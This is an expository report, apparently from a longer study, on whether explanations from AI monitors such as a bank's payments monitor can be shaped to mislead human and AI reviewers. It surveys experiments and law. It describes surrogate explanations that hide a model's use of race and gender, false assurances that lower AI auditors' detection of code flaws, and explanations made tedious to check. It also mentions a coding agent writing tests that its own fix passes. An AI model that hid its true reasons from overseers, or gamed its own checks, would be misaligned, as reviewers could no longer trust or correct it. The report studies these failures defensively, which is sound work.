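A misleading explanation does harm only if it changes what a reviewer believes or does. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) ran the first systematic test of this in *How do I fool you?*, using a bail model they had deliberately made objectionable.

### Law students judge a biased model

Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students who had at least some knowledge of how judges decide on bail, and showed them the 37 features in a set of American court records. The students agreed that a bail model should leave out race and gender. The features they most wanted it to use were previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender, ignored previous jail time and failures to appear, and still classified 83 per cent of defendants correctly.

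Each of 41 students saw one rule list and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it. Some students saw the model itself, which was possible because it consisted of readable rules. The others saw surrogate rule lists, fitted to the model's verdicts by a program that can ban some features and reward the use of others. This program only controls which features the rules mention, whereas LaundryML looks for a surrogate that treats groups equally.

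| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the two favourites | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with the two favourites only | 98.2% | 88% |

The students' decisions depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the list, and their written reasons confirmed this. All three surrogates matched the model almost perfectly, so differences in fidelity can't explain the result. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but the warning didn't help.

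Each group had only about ten people, so one answer moves a percentage by about ten points. The contrast between the lists with and without race and gender is too large to be due to chance. The difference between 70 and 88 per cent, which Lakkaraju and Bastani attribute to the favourite features, could come from one or two people's answers.

Six other students could question the model through an interactive tool, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. This is encouraging, but the sample was very small and the tool gave honest answers. A supplier with something to hide might also control the tool, and could make its answers misleading.

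These students were deciding whether to deploy a model, which is an auditor's task. A reviewer in the bank's fraud team has to decide whether one verdict is right, and other experiments have used tasks closer to that.

### Trust in wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people an AI's answers to exam questions, each with a short explanation written by a language model. Every participant saw 40 questions on subjects from medicine to law. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

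Participants cited the explanation as the reason for their level of trust in about 65 per cent of cases. Their average trust in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. People who knew something about the subject could evidently tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, unlike those who relied on the explanation.

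The first comparison probably exaggerates the problem. Participants gave their reasons after seeing the answers, and someone who recognised a mistake would tend to cite their own knowledge. The cases where participants cited the explanation would then mostly be ones where they noticed no mistake. Across all cases, participants trusted wrong answers about 0.37 points less than right ones.

Fan and colleagues present the study as a test of an attack in which someone words an explanation so that people keep trusting a wrong answer. But they compared wrong answers with right ones and explained both in the same styles, so their design can't show how much the wording contributes to that trust. If trust in the two is nearly equal, the explanations may have been persuasive, or participants may simply have been unable to tell which answers were right. Measuring the effect of the wording would require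 giving some people a wrong answer with a persuasive explanation, and others the same wrong answer with a plain explanation or none.

The results by question difficulty fit both readings. On easy questions, trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, by 0.20 points. They also trusted wrong answers more in medicine and biology (5.10 against 4.76), but much less in mathematics and logic (3.95 against 4.98), where a reader can follow the argument and perhaps find the mistake. Participants learned little during the study. Their average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the 40 questions, although three quarters of the answers were wrong.

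Reviewers may also act differently from what their ratings suggest. A reviewer who would rate a flag at 4.5 out of 7 still has to either freeze the payment or release it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, which is a state of mind, from reliance, which is an action. People's reliance may not match their trust because time pressure and workload also affect what they do.

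### How many wrong answers people accept

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, a study by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), participants judged whether an AI's answers to difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics problems were right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. All had finished secondary school, so they could follow an explanation, but few could have solved the problems themselves. Each participant saw eight problems, four of which the AI had answered wrongly.

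The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw the full working notes of DeepSeek-R1, the model that had produced the answer, and the third saw a summary of those notes. The fourth read a one-sided explanation by another model, which argued that the answer was right. The fifth read arguments for and against the answer.

The most important number for a reviewer is the share of wrong answers that people accepted. It follows from two other figures in the paper. Recall is the share of right answers that participants accepted, and accuracy is the share of all their judgments that were correct. Since half of the answers were right and half were wrong, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers rejected. Rearranging gives

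share of wrong answers accepted = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

For three of the groups, this works out as follows:

- Answer only: 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538 = 0.53
- One-sided explanation: 1 + 0.750 − 2 × 0.583 = 0.58
- Arguments for and against: 1 + 0.677 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.47

Palod and colleagues also report these shares directly, and the table uses their figures, which differ from the calculated ones by about a percentage point. The last column gives the paper's own measure, "false trust", which is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

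| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Full working notes | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the notes | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest in the group that saw no explanation, although the one-sided explanation led people to accept more wrong answers. It increased their acceptance of right answers even more, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of those they accepted. Suppose people judge 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Without an explanation, they accept 60 of the right answers and 54 of the wrong ones, so 54 of 114 accepted answers are wrong, or 47 per cent. With the one-sided explanation, they accept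 74 and 58, so 58 of 132 are wrong, or 44 per cent.

The paper's statement that one-sided explanations and working notes increased false trust compared with no explanation is therefore wrong under its own definition of the term. A bank would probably care about both the share of wrong verdicts that reviewers accept, which determines how many errors get past them, and false trust, which measures how often an approved verdict is wrong.

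The differences in how many wrong answers reviewers accepted are also small. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the one-sided explanation accounts for about four extra mistakes, and the arguments for and against prevented about seven. Chance could easily produce either difference. The increase in right answers accepted, from 60 to 74 per cent, is somewhat less likely to be due to chance.

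An explanation can improve a reader's sensitivity, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, or shift their criterion, which is how readily they accept any answer. The gap between the first two columns of the table is a rough measure of sensitivity. It was 6 points for the answer alone, 16 for the one-sided explanation, 21 for the full notes, and 21 for the arguments for and against. The last two groups were equally sensitive by this measure, but readers of the notes accepted more answers, both right and wrong.

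Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how useful they were. In 83 per cent of cases, participants said the one-sided explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for the working notes. But the model that wrote the one-sided explanation had not produced the answer and had no access to the reasoning behind it. Participants accepted 87 per cent of the answers when they found the working notes helpful and 36 per cent when they found them unhelpful. Their judgments were less accurate when they found the notes helpful, at 56 per cent compared with 67 per cent.

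### Arguments for and against

The two-sided explanation worked best in this study. Reviewers who saw it accepted the fewest wrong answers, and they accepted no fewer right ones than reviewers who saw the answer alone. For the payments monitor, it might list the quick transfer and the new payee as reasons to suspect the €9,400 payment, then add that the customer had just sold a car and the payee is a registered builder.

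The evidence for the method is still thin. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested a simpler version with people judging whether reviews were positive or negative. Some participants saw the words that supported the AI's verdict highlighted. Others also saw the words that supported the opposite verdict, highlighted in a different colour. In a pilot study, highlighting both sets of words made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. In the main study, with about 100 people in each group, the two kinds of highlighting led to about the same accuracy.

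Bansal and colleagues also tested an adaptive version, which gave both sides only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in the uncertain cases, as intended, but they didn't reach the right answer any more often.

Counter-arguments can be poor too. In one example from Palod and colleagues, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer mostly listed mistakes that someone might have made but the AI had not. Such objections could mislead a reader who would otherwise have been right. In the payments setting, a supplier that writes both sides could also make its verdict look well tested by including only weak objections. Nobody in these experiments wrote the arguments with that aim.

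### When explanations help

Many earlier studies had concluded that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in those studies the AI was far more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their score. In one of these studies, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews, a task close to content monitoring. They were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent when they saw the AI's verdicts and explanations, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time, so leaving the people out would have given the best accuracy.

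In experiments with 1,626 participants, Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as a person. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's verdict and its confidence reached 89 per cent, better than either alone. Those who also saw explanations reached 88 per cent, so the explanations did not improve accuracy.

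On the beer reviews and on logic questions from a law-school admission test, explanations had two opposite effects that the averages hid. They made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes. Explanations written by a person were not clearly better than automatic ones on either kind of review.

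*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the reader check the answer. Its example is an AI that reports whether a maze has a way through. Finding a path takes a long time, but if the AI draws one, a person can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall. The person doesn't need to know how the AI found the path or whether the AI is honest.

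Most monitors' explanations don't let the reviewer verify the conclusion. "Speed: +0.55" describes how the monitor reached its score, but doesn't let the reviewer establish whether the customer is a launderer. A reference to a police report that names the payee's account would come closer, since the reviewer could look it up. Even then, a failed check may not show that the conclusion is wrong. A maze may have a way out even if the path the AI draws runs through a wall, and the customer may be a launderer even if the police report doesn't exist.

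To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from published experiments. In five of them, people given explanations clearly did better than either people or the AI alone, and Fok and Weld classified only those five as cases where the explanation let people check the AI's answer. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because they classified the explanations themselves and already knew the results. Still, the 29 results show that lists of important features, the most common kind of explanation, have rarely produced a benefit.

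Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to decisions about individual cases, but they accept that a faithful explanation may help someone debug or audit a model. At the bank, the reviewer of the €9,400 payment would therefore benefit most from checkable evidence about the customer, while an auditor looking for discrimination would need to know what information the monitor actually used.

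### The cost of checking

An explanation that can be checked helps only if someone checks it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. Suppose a reviewer believes that one flag in 20 is wrong, and that catching a wrong one saves her an hour of dealing with complaints. A check that always catches the mistake would then save her an average of three minutes per flag. On this account, she will use an explanation that lets her check a flag in one minute, but not one that takes ten.

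In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations reduced how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers on harder mazes, where following the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, but made no difference on easy ones. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to read. Paying people more for correct answers also made them accept fewer wrong ones. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation simpler.

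The effort of checking an explanation could account for many of the disappointing results elsewhere. In a reading test, for instance, checking the AI's written argument takes about as much effort as reading the passage, so people either do the task themselves or accept the answer. Someone who wants a verdict to pass could therefore mislead a reviewer without stating anything false, by making the explanation long and tedious to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the difficulty of their explanations only as part of an experiment, and did not study anyone doing so to mislead reviewers.

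An alternative is to make people think before they accept an answer, for example by delaying the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures led people to accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. The measures seem to have increased people's general reluctance to accept answers more than their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

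### Experiments with fraud analysts

In the new experiments described so far, participants judged a bail model, exam answers, product reviews or mazes, and most of them were students or people recruited online. None of these experiments used a real monitoring task. Two other studies did, with professional fraud analysts and real card transactions.

Jesus and colleagues compared analysts who saw only the transaction data, analysts who also saw the monitor's score, and analysts who saw an explanation as well. The monitor was a production system. Fok and Weld count this among the studies in which explanations did not help people and AI together do better than either alone.

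The second study is *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. According to *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), analysts reviewed 500 transactions with each of three explainers, LIME and two methods designed for decision trees, and 500 more in each of two comparison groups without explanations. The researchers also let analysts pass suspicious transactions to a senior colleague, as they would at work, and penalized the extra time this took. They added one group that saw random explanations and another that saw irrelevant ones. If analysts do as well with these as with genuine explanations, the content of the explanations isn't helping them.

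Neither study gave analysts deliberately misleading explanations. A random explanation names odd features as often as innocent ones, so it is a much weaker test than a surrogate built to leave out country of birth. We therefore have to rely largely on inference to predict how experienced analysts would react to deliberate deception. They can see the transaction itself, and Fan and colleagues found that people who relied on their own knowledge distinguished right from wrong answers much better. But the law students were misled despite knowing the subject, because they couldn't work out from their knowledge of bail what the model had used. Experience likewise helps an analyst more in spotting a wrong verdict than in spotting a false reason for a right one.

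### When the reviewer is another AI

Organisations increasingly use one language model to review the work of another, so it matters whether AI reviewers are as easy to persuade as people. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 19 tasks and collected 4,551 usable judgments. In each task, an assistant recommended a restaurant for a request with several requirements, such as a low price and good service. The model being tested saw the recommendation and a set of customer reviews, then accepted or rejected the recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong, one of the customer reviews always revealed the problem.

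The researchers varied how much detail the assistant gave about its work. In the simplest condition, it gave only the recommendation. In the others, it added a short summary of its steps, a detailed account of checking each requirement, or a detailed account plus a claim that it had verified one requirement again. When the recommendation was wrong, it broke that requirement.

The reviewers rejected more than 99 per cent of the wrong recommendations whatever the assistant wrote, including the false assurance, and nearly always named the requirement that the restaurant failed to meet. But more elaborate accounts made some of them reject more correct recommendations. Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 58 per cent of correct recommendations when the assistant gave no account and 96 per cent when it gave the most elaborate one. The share rose from 37 to 58 per cent and from 53 to 75 per cent for two other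 open models. It rose much less for two Claude models, from 22 to 30 per cent and from 26 to 37 per cent.

On average, the reviewers remained about as able to tell correct work from incorrect work, and their accuracy fell entirely because they became more inclined to reject. Chen, Zheng and colleagues calculated that a detailed account was worth having only if missing an error did about 15 times as much harm as rejecting correct work. Qwen's confidence didn't help identify its wrong rejections either, averaging 94.4 out of 100 for those and 94.9 when it rightly accepted a recommendation.

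Part of this suspicion was reasonable. In half of the tests, the customer reviews didn't include restaurant names, so a model told to verify every claim often couldn't. About 60 per cent of the reasons given for wrong rejections in those tests concerned this problem. When the researchers labelled each review with the restaurant's name, that complaint disappeared and wrong rejections became much rarer, but Qwen's share still rose from 25 to 65 per cent as the accounts became more elaborate.

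If the same happened with payments, a long, careful explanation attached to a correct flag might help a money launderer, because it could lead an AI reviewer to dismiss the flag. This is speculative, since the study covered only restaurant recommendations, and the evidence against a wrong recommendation was always visible.

Misleading explanations can fool AI reviewers when the evidence is harder to find. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) is the study of AI reviewers closest to an actual monitoring task, because it had language models look for security flaws in real computer code. It ran 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations on 916 pairs of functions, each consisting of a flawed version and its repaired version. Along with the code, the models received notes from an analysis program. Some notes were true, while others falsely stated that a missing safety check was present or that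 an existing check was missing.

False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often than false assurances, plausibly because false warnings are easier to refute. A model can refute the claim that a check is missing by finding the check, but to refute the claim that a check is present, it has to search the whole function without finding one. In *Beyond Accuracy*, by contrast, a single customer review was enough to refute a false assurance.

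Telling the models to treat the notes with caution did not reliably help. The most successful instruction in the first set of tests failed when Liu and Gao tried it again on new code. Having the model check each note against the code in a separate step, and then showing it which notes had failed, worked better. For one model, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points and did no harm when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. A bank could similarly have its AI reviewer check a reassuring reason such as "established payee" against the payment history before the reviewer sees the monitor's verdict.

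## What an explanation can prove when an adversary can shape it

The attacks on explanations and the experiments with readers together support an argument about how much an explanation can prove. It has four premises:

1. Reviewers decide whether to trust a monitor mainly by its explanations.
2. The explanations can change while the verdicts stay the same.
3. Someone has both a motive to change them and the access to do it.
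4. Reviewers can't tell when this has happened.

If all four premises hold, a good explanation is weak evidence that a monitor is sound, but reviewers treat it as strong evidence. Here a monitor is sound if it reaches its verdicts for acceptable reasons, and an explanation is good if a careful reviewer would accept it. A payments monitor that flags customers for their country of birth is unsound even if most of its flags are right, and "speed and a new payee" is a good explanation whether or not it is true. The first premise is necessary because weak evidence would do no harm if reviewers ignored explanations.

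### How manipulation changes the odds

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 95 per cent of the monitors on the market are sound. A bank examines a monitor's explanations before buying it, and they look good for 90 per cent of sound monitors and 30 per cent of faulty ones. Out of 1,000 monitors, 950 are sound and 855 of those look good. Of the 50 faulty ones, 15 look good. The chance that a monitor with good explanations is sound is therefore

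855 / (855 + 15) = 0.983

The examination has raised the bank's confidence that the monitor is sound from 95 to 98.3 per cent. If the suppliers of faulty monitors manipulate the explanations until 90 per cent of these monitors look good too, 45 faulty monitors will look good instead of 15. The chance that any monitor that looks good is sound then falls to 855 / (855 + 45) = 0.95, the same as before the examination. A bank that doesn't know about the manipulation will still put the chance of a fault at 1.7 per cent, when it is actually 5 per cent.

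In practice, perhaps only some suppliers would manipulate. The table assumes that a manipulated monitor looks good 90 per cent of the time.

| Suppliers of faulty monitors who manipulate | Faulty monitors that look good | Chance of a fault if the explanations look good | Chance of a fault if they look bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 1.7% | 26.9% |
| Half | 60% | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| All | 90% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

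Bad explanations keep more of their value as evidence than good ones because suppliers have no reason to fake them. When half the suppliers manipulate their explanations, a bad explanation still raises the estimated chance of a fault from 5 to 17.4 per cent, while a good one lowers it only to 3.4 per cent. A launderer, however, might fake a bad explanation to make a bank distrust a flag.

Asking more people to read the same explanations makes the error worse if the bank counts each approval as independent evidence. When a second auditor also approves them, the bank's estimate of the chance of a fault falls to 0.6 per cent, but the true chance is still 5 per cent if all the suppliers of faulty monitors manipulate their explanations.

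### How well the premises hold

The best-supported claim is that explanations can change while verdicts stay the same, at least when the attacker controls the model or the explainer. Attacks that changed only the input mostly failed against security classifiers. When a monitor writes its own reasons, they may never have matched its computation, so its explanations can change while its verdicts stay the same even without an attack.

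Whether reviewers rely mainly on explanations depends on their job. The law students who judged a bail model had little other evidence, and far more of them trusted it when the rule list explaining it left out race and gender. A fraud analyst can also look at the payment and may know how often the monitor has been right.

According to Bordt and colleagues, the idea that explanations create trust is a controversial hypothesis that seems to rest on an analogy with human experts. When an expert's decision surprises us, we ask for reasons, and we trust the expert more if those reasons and later decisions prove sound. We often can't test the explanation of a single automated decision this way.

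*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026), a conceptual paper on the security of AI agents, points out another weakness in the analogy. People say "I don't know" or pass a hard case to someone else, and their colleagues learn to read these signals. But current AI systems write almost as fluently when they lack a sound basis for a claim as when they have one.

The premise about motive and access is the hardest to quantify. A supplier selling a faulty monitor has both motive and access, as does anyone who configures the explainer and whose success depends on the monitor's approval. A launderer has the motive but rarely the access. The experiments show what such people could do but not how many of them do it, so a bank wouldn't know which row of the table applies to it.

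Reviewers who only read the explanations seem unable to tell whether they have been manipulated. An auditor who can query the monitor has a better chance, and some tests have caught dishonest classifiers in experiments. Bordt and colleagues expect that reading the source code could uncover some explicit attacks. They doubt it would help against a supplier who picks the model with the most convenient explanations from several equally accurate ones. The examiner would have to argue that a network design or setting was illegitimate even though it works well and breaks no rule.

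The argument is therefore strongest when someone approves a monitor based on explanations the supplier has shaped, and weakest when an analyst checks the facts of each payment.

### Bad decisions without a changed verdict

A false explanation can do damage even if every verdict stays the same, because it can distort at least three of the decisions people make about the monitor and about what to do with its verdicts.

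Suppose a bank is deciding whether to approve a monitor that may be faulty. An undetected fault would cost the bank €2 million in fines and compensation, and an independent test that always finds the fault costs €60,000. The test is worth buying if the chance of a fault is above 3 per cent. After reading good explanations, the bank puts the chance at 1.7 per cent. Its expected loss without the test is then about €34,000, so it doesn't buy the test. But if the suppliers have manipulated the explanations, the chance is 5 per cent and the expected loss is €100,000, so the bank should have paid for the test.

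Measuring accuracy might not correct this mistake. The monitor that learned to look for a code that staff typed into confirmed fraud cases would do very well on old cases but fail on new payments, where nobody has typed the code yet. The bank's best warning would have been an explanation that showed the monitor was relying on the code.

A manipulated explanation may lead a reviewer to dismiss a correct flag. Suppose the monitor rightly flags the €9,400 payment, but the launderer has made the explanation list "hyphen in the payment reference" as the main reason. The reviewer takes this for a software glitch and releases the money. But if four in ten flags at this score have turned out to be fraud, a strange reason that the customer may have caused does little to lower those odds. It might even raise them, since innocent customers have no reason to tamper with explanations.

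This attack would be difficult against a classifier that reads a table of features, but probably easier against a language model that reads the customer's message. Dykstra suggests that attackers might also time their actions for when reviewers have too many alerts, or exploit the fatigue of approving many small changes. A tired reviewer is likely to rely more on the summary on the screen.

Manipulated explanations may also lead engineers to repair the wrong part of a monitor. Suppose innocent customers complain about being flagged, and the explanations mostly list "new payee". The engineers retrain the monitor to give new payees less weight. But the manipulation had changed only the explanations, and the monitor was really flagging customers because of their country of birth. The same customers are still flagged, and the monitor now misses launderers who do use new payees.

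Customers can make a similar mistake. Bordt and colleagues note that people use explanations to get a better result next time, and that a false explanation doesn't help them do so. A customer who wrongly believes that the new payee caused the flag might send a few small payments to that payee first, and then have the large one frozen anyway.

### Monitors selected for their explanations

Explanations can lose their value even if nobody intends to deceive. Suppose the bank's own developers show a monitor's explanations to reviewers. If the reviewers dislike them, the developers change the explainer's settings or retrain the monitor from a different random starting point, then try again.

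With the same invented rates, a faulty monitor has a 30 per cent chance of looking good at each attempt. If the attempts are independent and the fault remains, its chance of looking good at least once in five attempts is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

If the bank allows up to five attempts, a sound monitor is almost certain to look good at least once. The chance that a monitor that passes is faulty is then 4.2 per cent, barely below the original 5 per cent. Reviewers who see only the last attempt and treat it as the first are misled, even if every explanation is the unaltered output of a standard explainer and the developers don't know that anything is wrong.

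Retrying causes trouble when developers treat the explanation itself as the thing to fix. It does no harm if they respond to a bad explanation by finding the fault and removing it, because the good explanation they end up with then reflects the repair.

Reviewers' preferences can also remove the most useful explanations. Suppose two versions of the monitor both rely on the code in the reference field. One has a faithful explainer that reports the code, which looks like a malfunction. The other has an explainer that lists speed and a new payee. Reviewers who don't know about the code will probably prefer the second version, so the bank will discard the one that would have exposed the fault.

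Training a monitor to write reasons that people like could have the same effect more quickly, since it amounts to many small rounds of selection. Ferreira and colleagues' experiments with reward models suggest this, but they used mathematics problems and short sentences. No published study seems to have examined monitors that a company selected or trained for the popularity of their explanations, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

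Dykstra describes a related problem with AI coding agents. In Dykstra's view, evidence is most risky when the process that benefits from a conclusion also produces or selects the evidence for it. For example, an agent may try to fix a security flaw and then write the tests that its fix passes. Passing them shows that the code does what the tests check, but the flaw may remain.

### Objections about access and motive

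Many of the attacks require access to the model's weights or control over its training, so most of a bank's customers can't carry them out, but the supplier who builds the monitor can. A bank can avoid relying on a supplier by building its own monitor, but its developers may still have a motive to manipulate the explanations if they want their project approved.

A related objection is that someone with that much access could corrupt the monitor's verdict instead of the explanation. A launderer with an accomplice at the supplier would surely prefer this. If the monitor clears the launderer's payments, no reviewer looks at them, and a false explanation is needed only if an auditor examines the cases later.

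The objection doesn't apply to a supplier who wants to sell a faulty monitor as it is, because this supplier is content with the verdicts and only needs to hide the reasons for them. Changing the verdicts would also be easier to detect, because the bank can compare them with confirmed fraud cases but has no list of the monitor's true reasons to compare with the explanations. The people to worry about are therefore mostly those who benefit from the monitor's verdicts or its sale and would lose something if others knew how it worked.

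Explanations are more useful in what Bordt and colleagues call cooperative settings, such as when a company develops a skin-cancer tool with the doctors who use it. Such explanations can still be wrong, but nobody is choosing the errors. In the invented example, the share of faulty monitors that look good would stay at 30 per cent, so a good explanation would be as strong a piece of evidence as the bank thinks it is.

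Shared goals don't always last, though. A supplier's engineers may produce an attribution to find a bug in their monitor, and the sales staff may later show the same attribution to a bank to convince it that nothing is wrong with the monitor. If the sales staff can choose among several attributions, the one they show the bank deserves less confidence than it did inside the company.

### Explanations that point to evidence

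An explanation that points to evidence the reviewer can check, such as a police report that names the payee's account, keeps much of its value even if the supplier is dishonest. For AI agents, Dykstra lists logs, test results and records of changes to a program as such evidence.

The evidence has to come from a source that the monitor doesn't control. Dykstra warns that a second AI model doesn't help much if it uses the same instructions, tools and data as the first.

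Checkable evidence is also better support for an individual flag than for the monitor that raised it. Suppose a monitor selects customers by country of birth and then searches their records for anything suspicious. With years of payments to search, it will often find something that is both suspicious and true. A reviewer who checks these facts will confirm them each time and may be right to freeze the payments. But customers born elsewhere may have equally suspicious records that the monitor never searched, so an auditor could confirm the evidence behind every flag without discovering the discrimination.

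### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These are either safety components of regulated products or systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. The list includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The high-risk rules would therefore probably cover the loan model that hid its use of gender, but not the payments monitor.

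Three articles of the Act cover explanations or the people who read them, and an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives individuals a separate right.

| Provision | Main requirement | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | High-risk systems must be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
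| AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively | Same dates as Article 13 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by certain decisions can demand an explanation | Formally since 2 August 2026, but its effect before December 2027 is unclear |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | People can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions | Already applies |

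None of the three AI Act articles expressly requires explanations to be faithful. Bordt and colleagues analysed a draft of Article 13 and concluded that it required some transparency about how a system works, but arguably no explanation in the sense computer scientists use the word. They urged legislators to be more specific. They also cited a warning by the legal scholars Edwards and Veale that a right to an explanation could create a "transparency fallacy", in which companies appear to comply without giving people anything useful.

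Article 14 comes closer. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able to "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available. One could argue that the explanation therefore has to be faithful, because a reviewer with a false explanation can't interpret the output correctly. But the article doesn't specify how to establish that an interpretation is correct, and it describes interpretation tools as a help without mentioning that they can mislead. It also requires that reviewers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but it doesn't mention relying too much on the explanation.

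Reviewers must also be able to override or stop the system. Dykstra argues that these powers mean little if the reviewer has only a generated summary and an "approve" button. The reviewer then becomes a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for decisions without being able to question them. A company with this arrangement might still satisfy much of Article 14 on paper.

Article 86, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation. A bank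 could therefore pass on a supplier's false explanation in good faith, and the explanation might appear to meet the standard if it were clear and well written.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened the duty to train staff, so companies must support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on both articles, which could specify whether an explanation has to be faithful.

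The start date of Article 86 is more confusing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the new law doesn't change the dates of obligations it doesn't specifically address, and Article 86 is one of these. But the right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. A customer who demanded an explanation in late 2026 could argue that a system's being listed in Annex III is enough, while the company could argue that no listed system is legally high-risk yet.

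Under the Act, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can fine a company it supervises for giving misleading answers to its requests for information. This protects the regulator, but not a reviewer who reads a misleading explanation during routine work.

The clearest support for faithfulness comes from the GDPR. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency later gave her information showing that she had very good credit. The Austrian court handling the dispute saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment that led to the refusal. It feared that the right to information would be useless if nobody could verify what a company disclosed, since any company could then give false information.

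An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed, as a check, that the agency disclose the woman's data, the formula and the value it gave to each factor, along with a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. A false formula would probably fail to reproduce the listed scores.

The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. This comes close to requiring faithful explanations, and one that left out the real reason for a decision would seem to violate the right. But the right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank might argue that it doesn't cover a human reviewer's decision to freeze a payment. The Court also ruled that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because the explanation has to be concise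 and intelligible. The company therefore has to simplify, which gives it some choice about what to leave out.

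## Testing a monitor without relying on its explanations

A bank that doubts a monitor's explanations can still test its verdicts by submitting cases whose correct answers the bank already knows. Manipulating only the explanations would not help a supplier pass this test.

### Planted cases

Suppose the bank invents 300 laundering payments and mixes them into a week of real ones, and the monitor flags all 300. If the monitor actually missed 1 per cent of such payments, the chance of a clean result would be

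0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

A higher miss rate would make a clean result even less likely, so the bank can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below about 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3/n after n cases without a miss. To lower it to 0.1 per cent, the bank would need about 3,000 such cases. A single miss among the 300 would raise the limit from 1 to 1.6 per cent.

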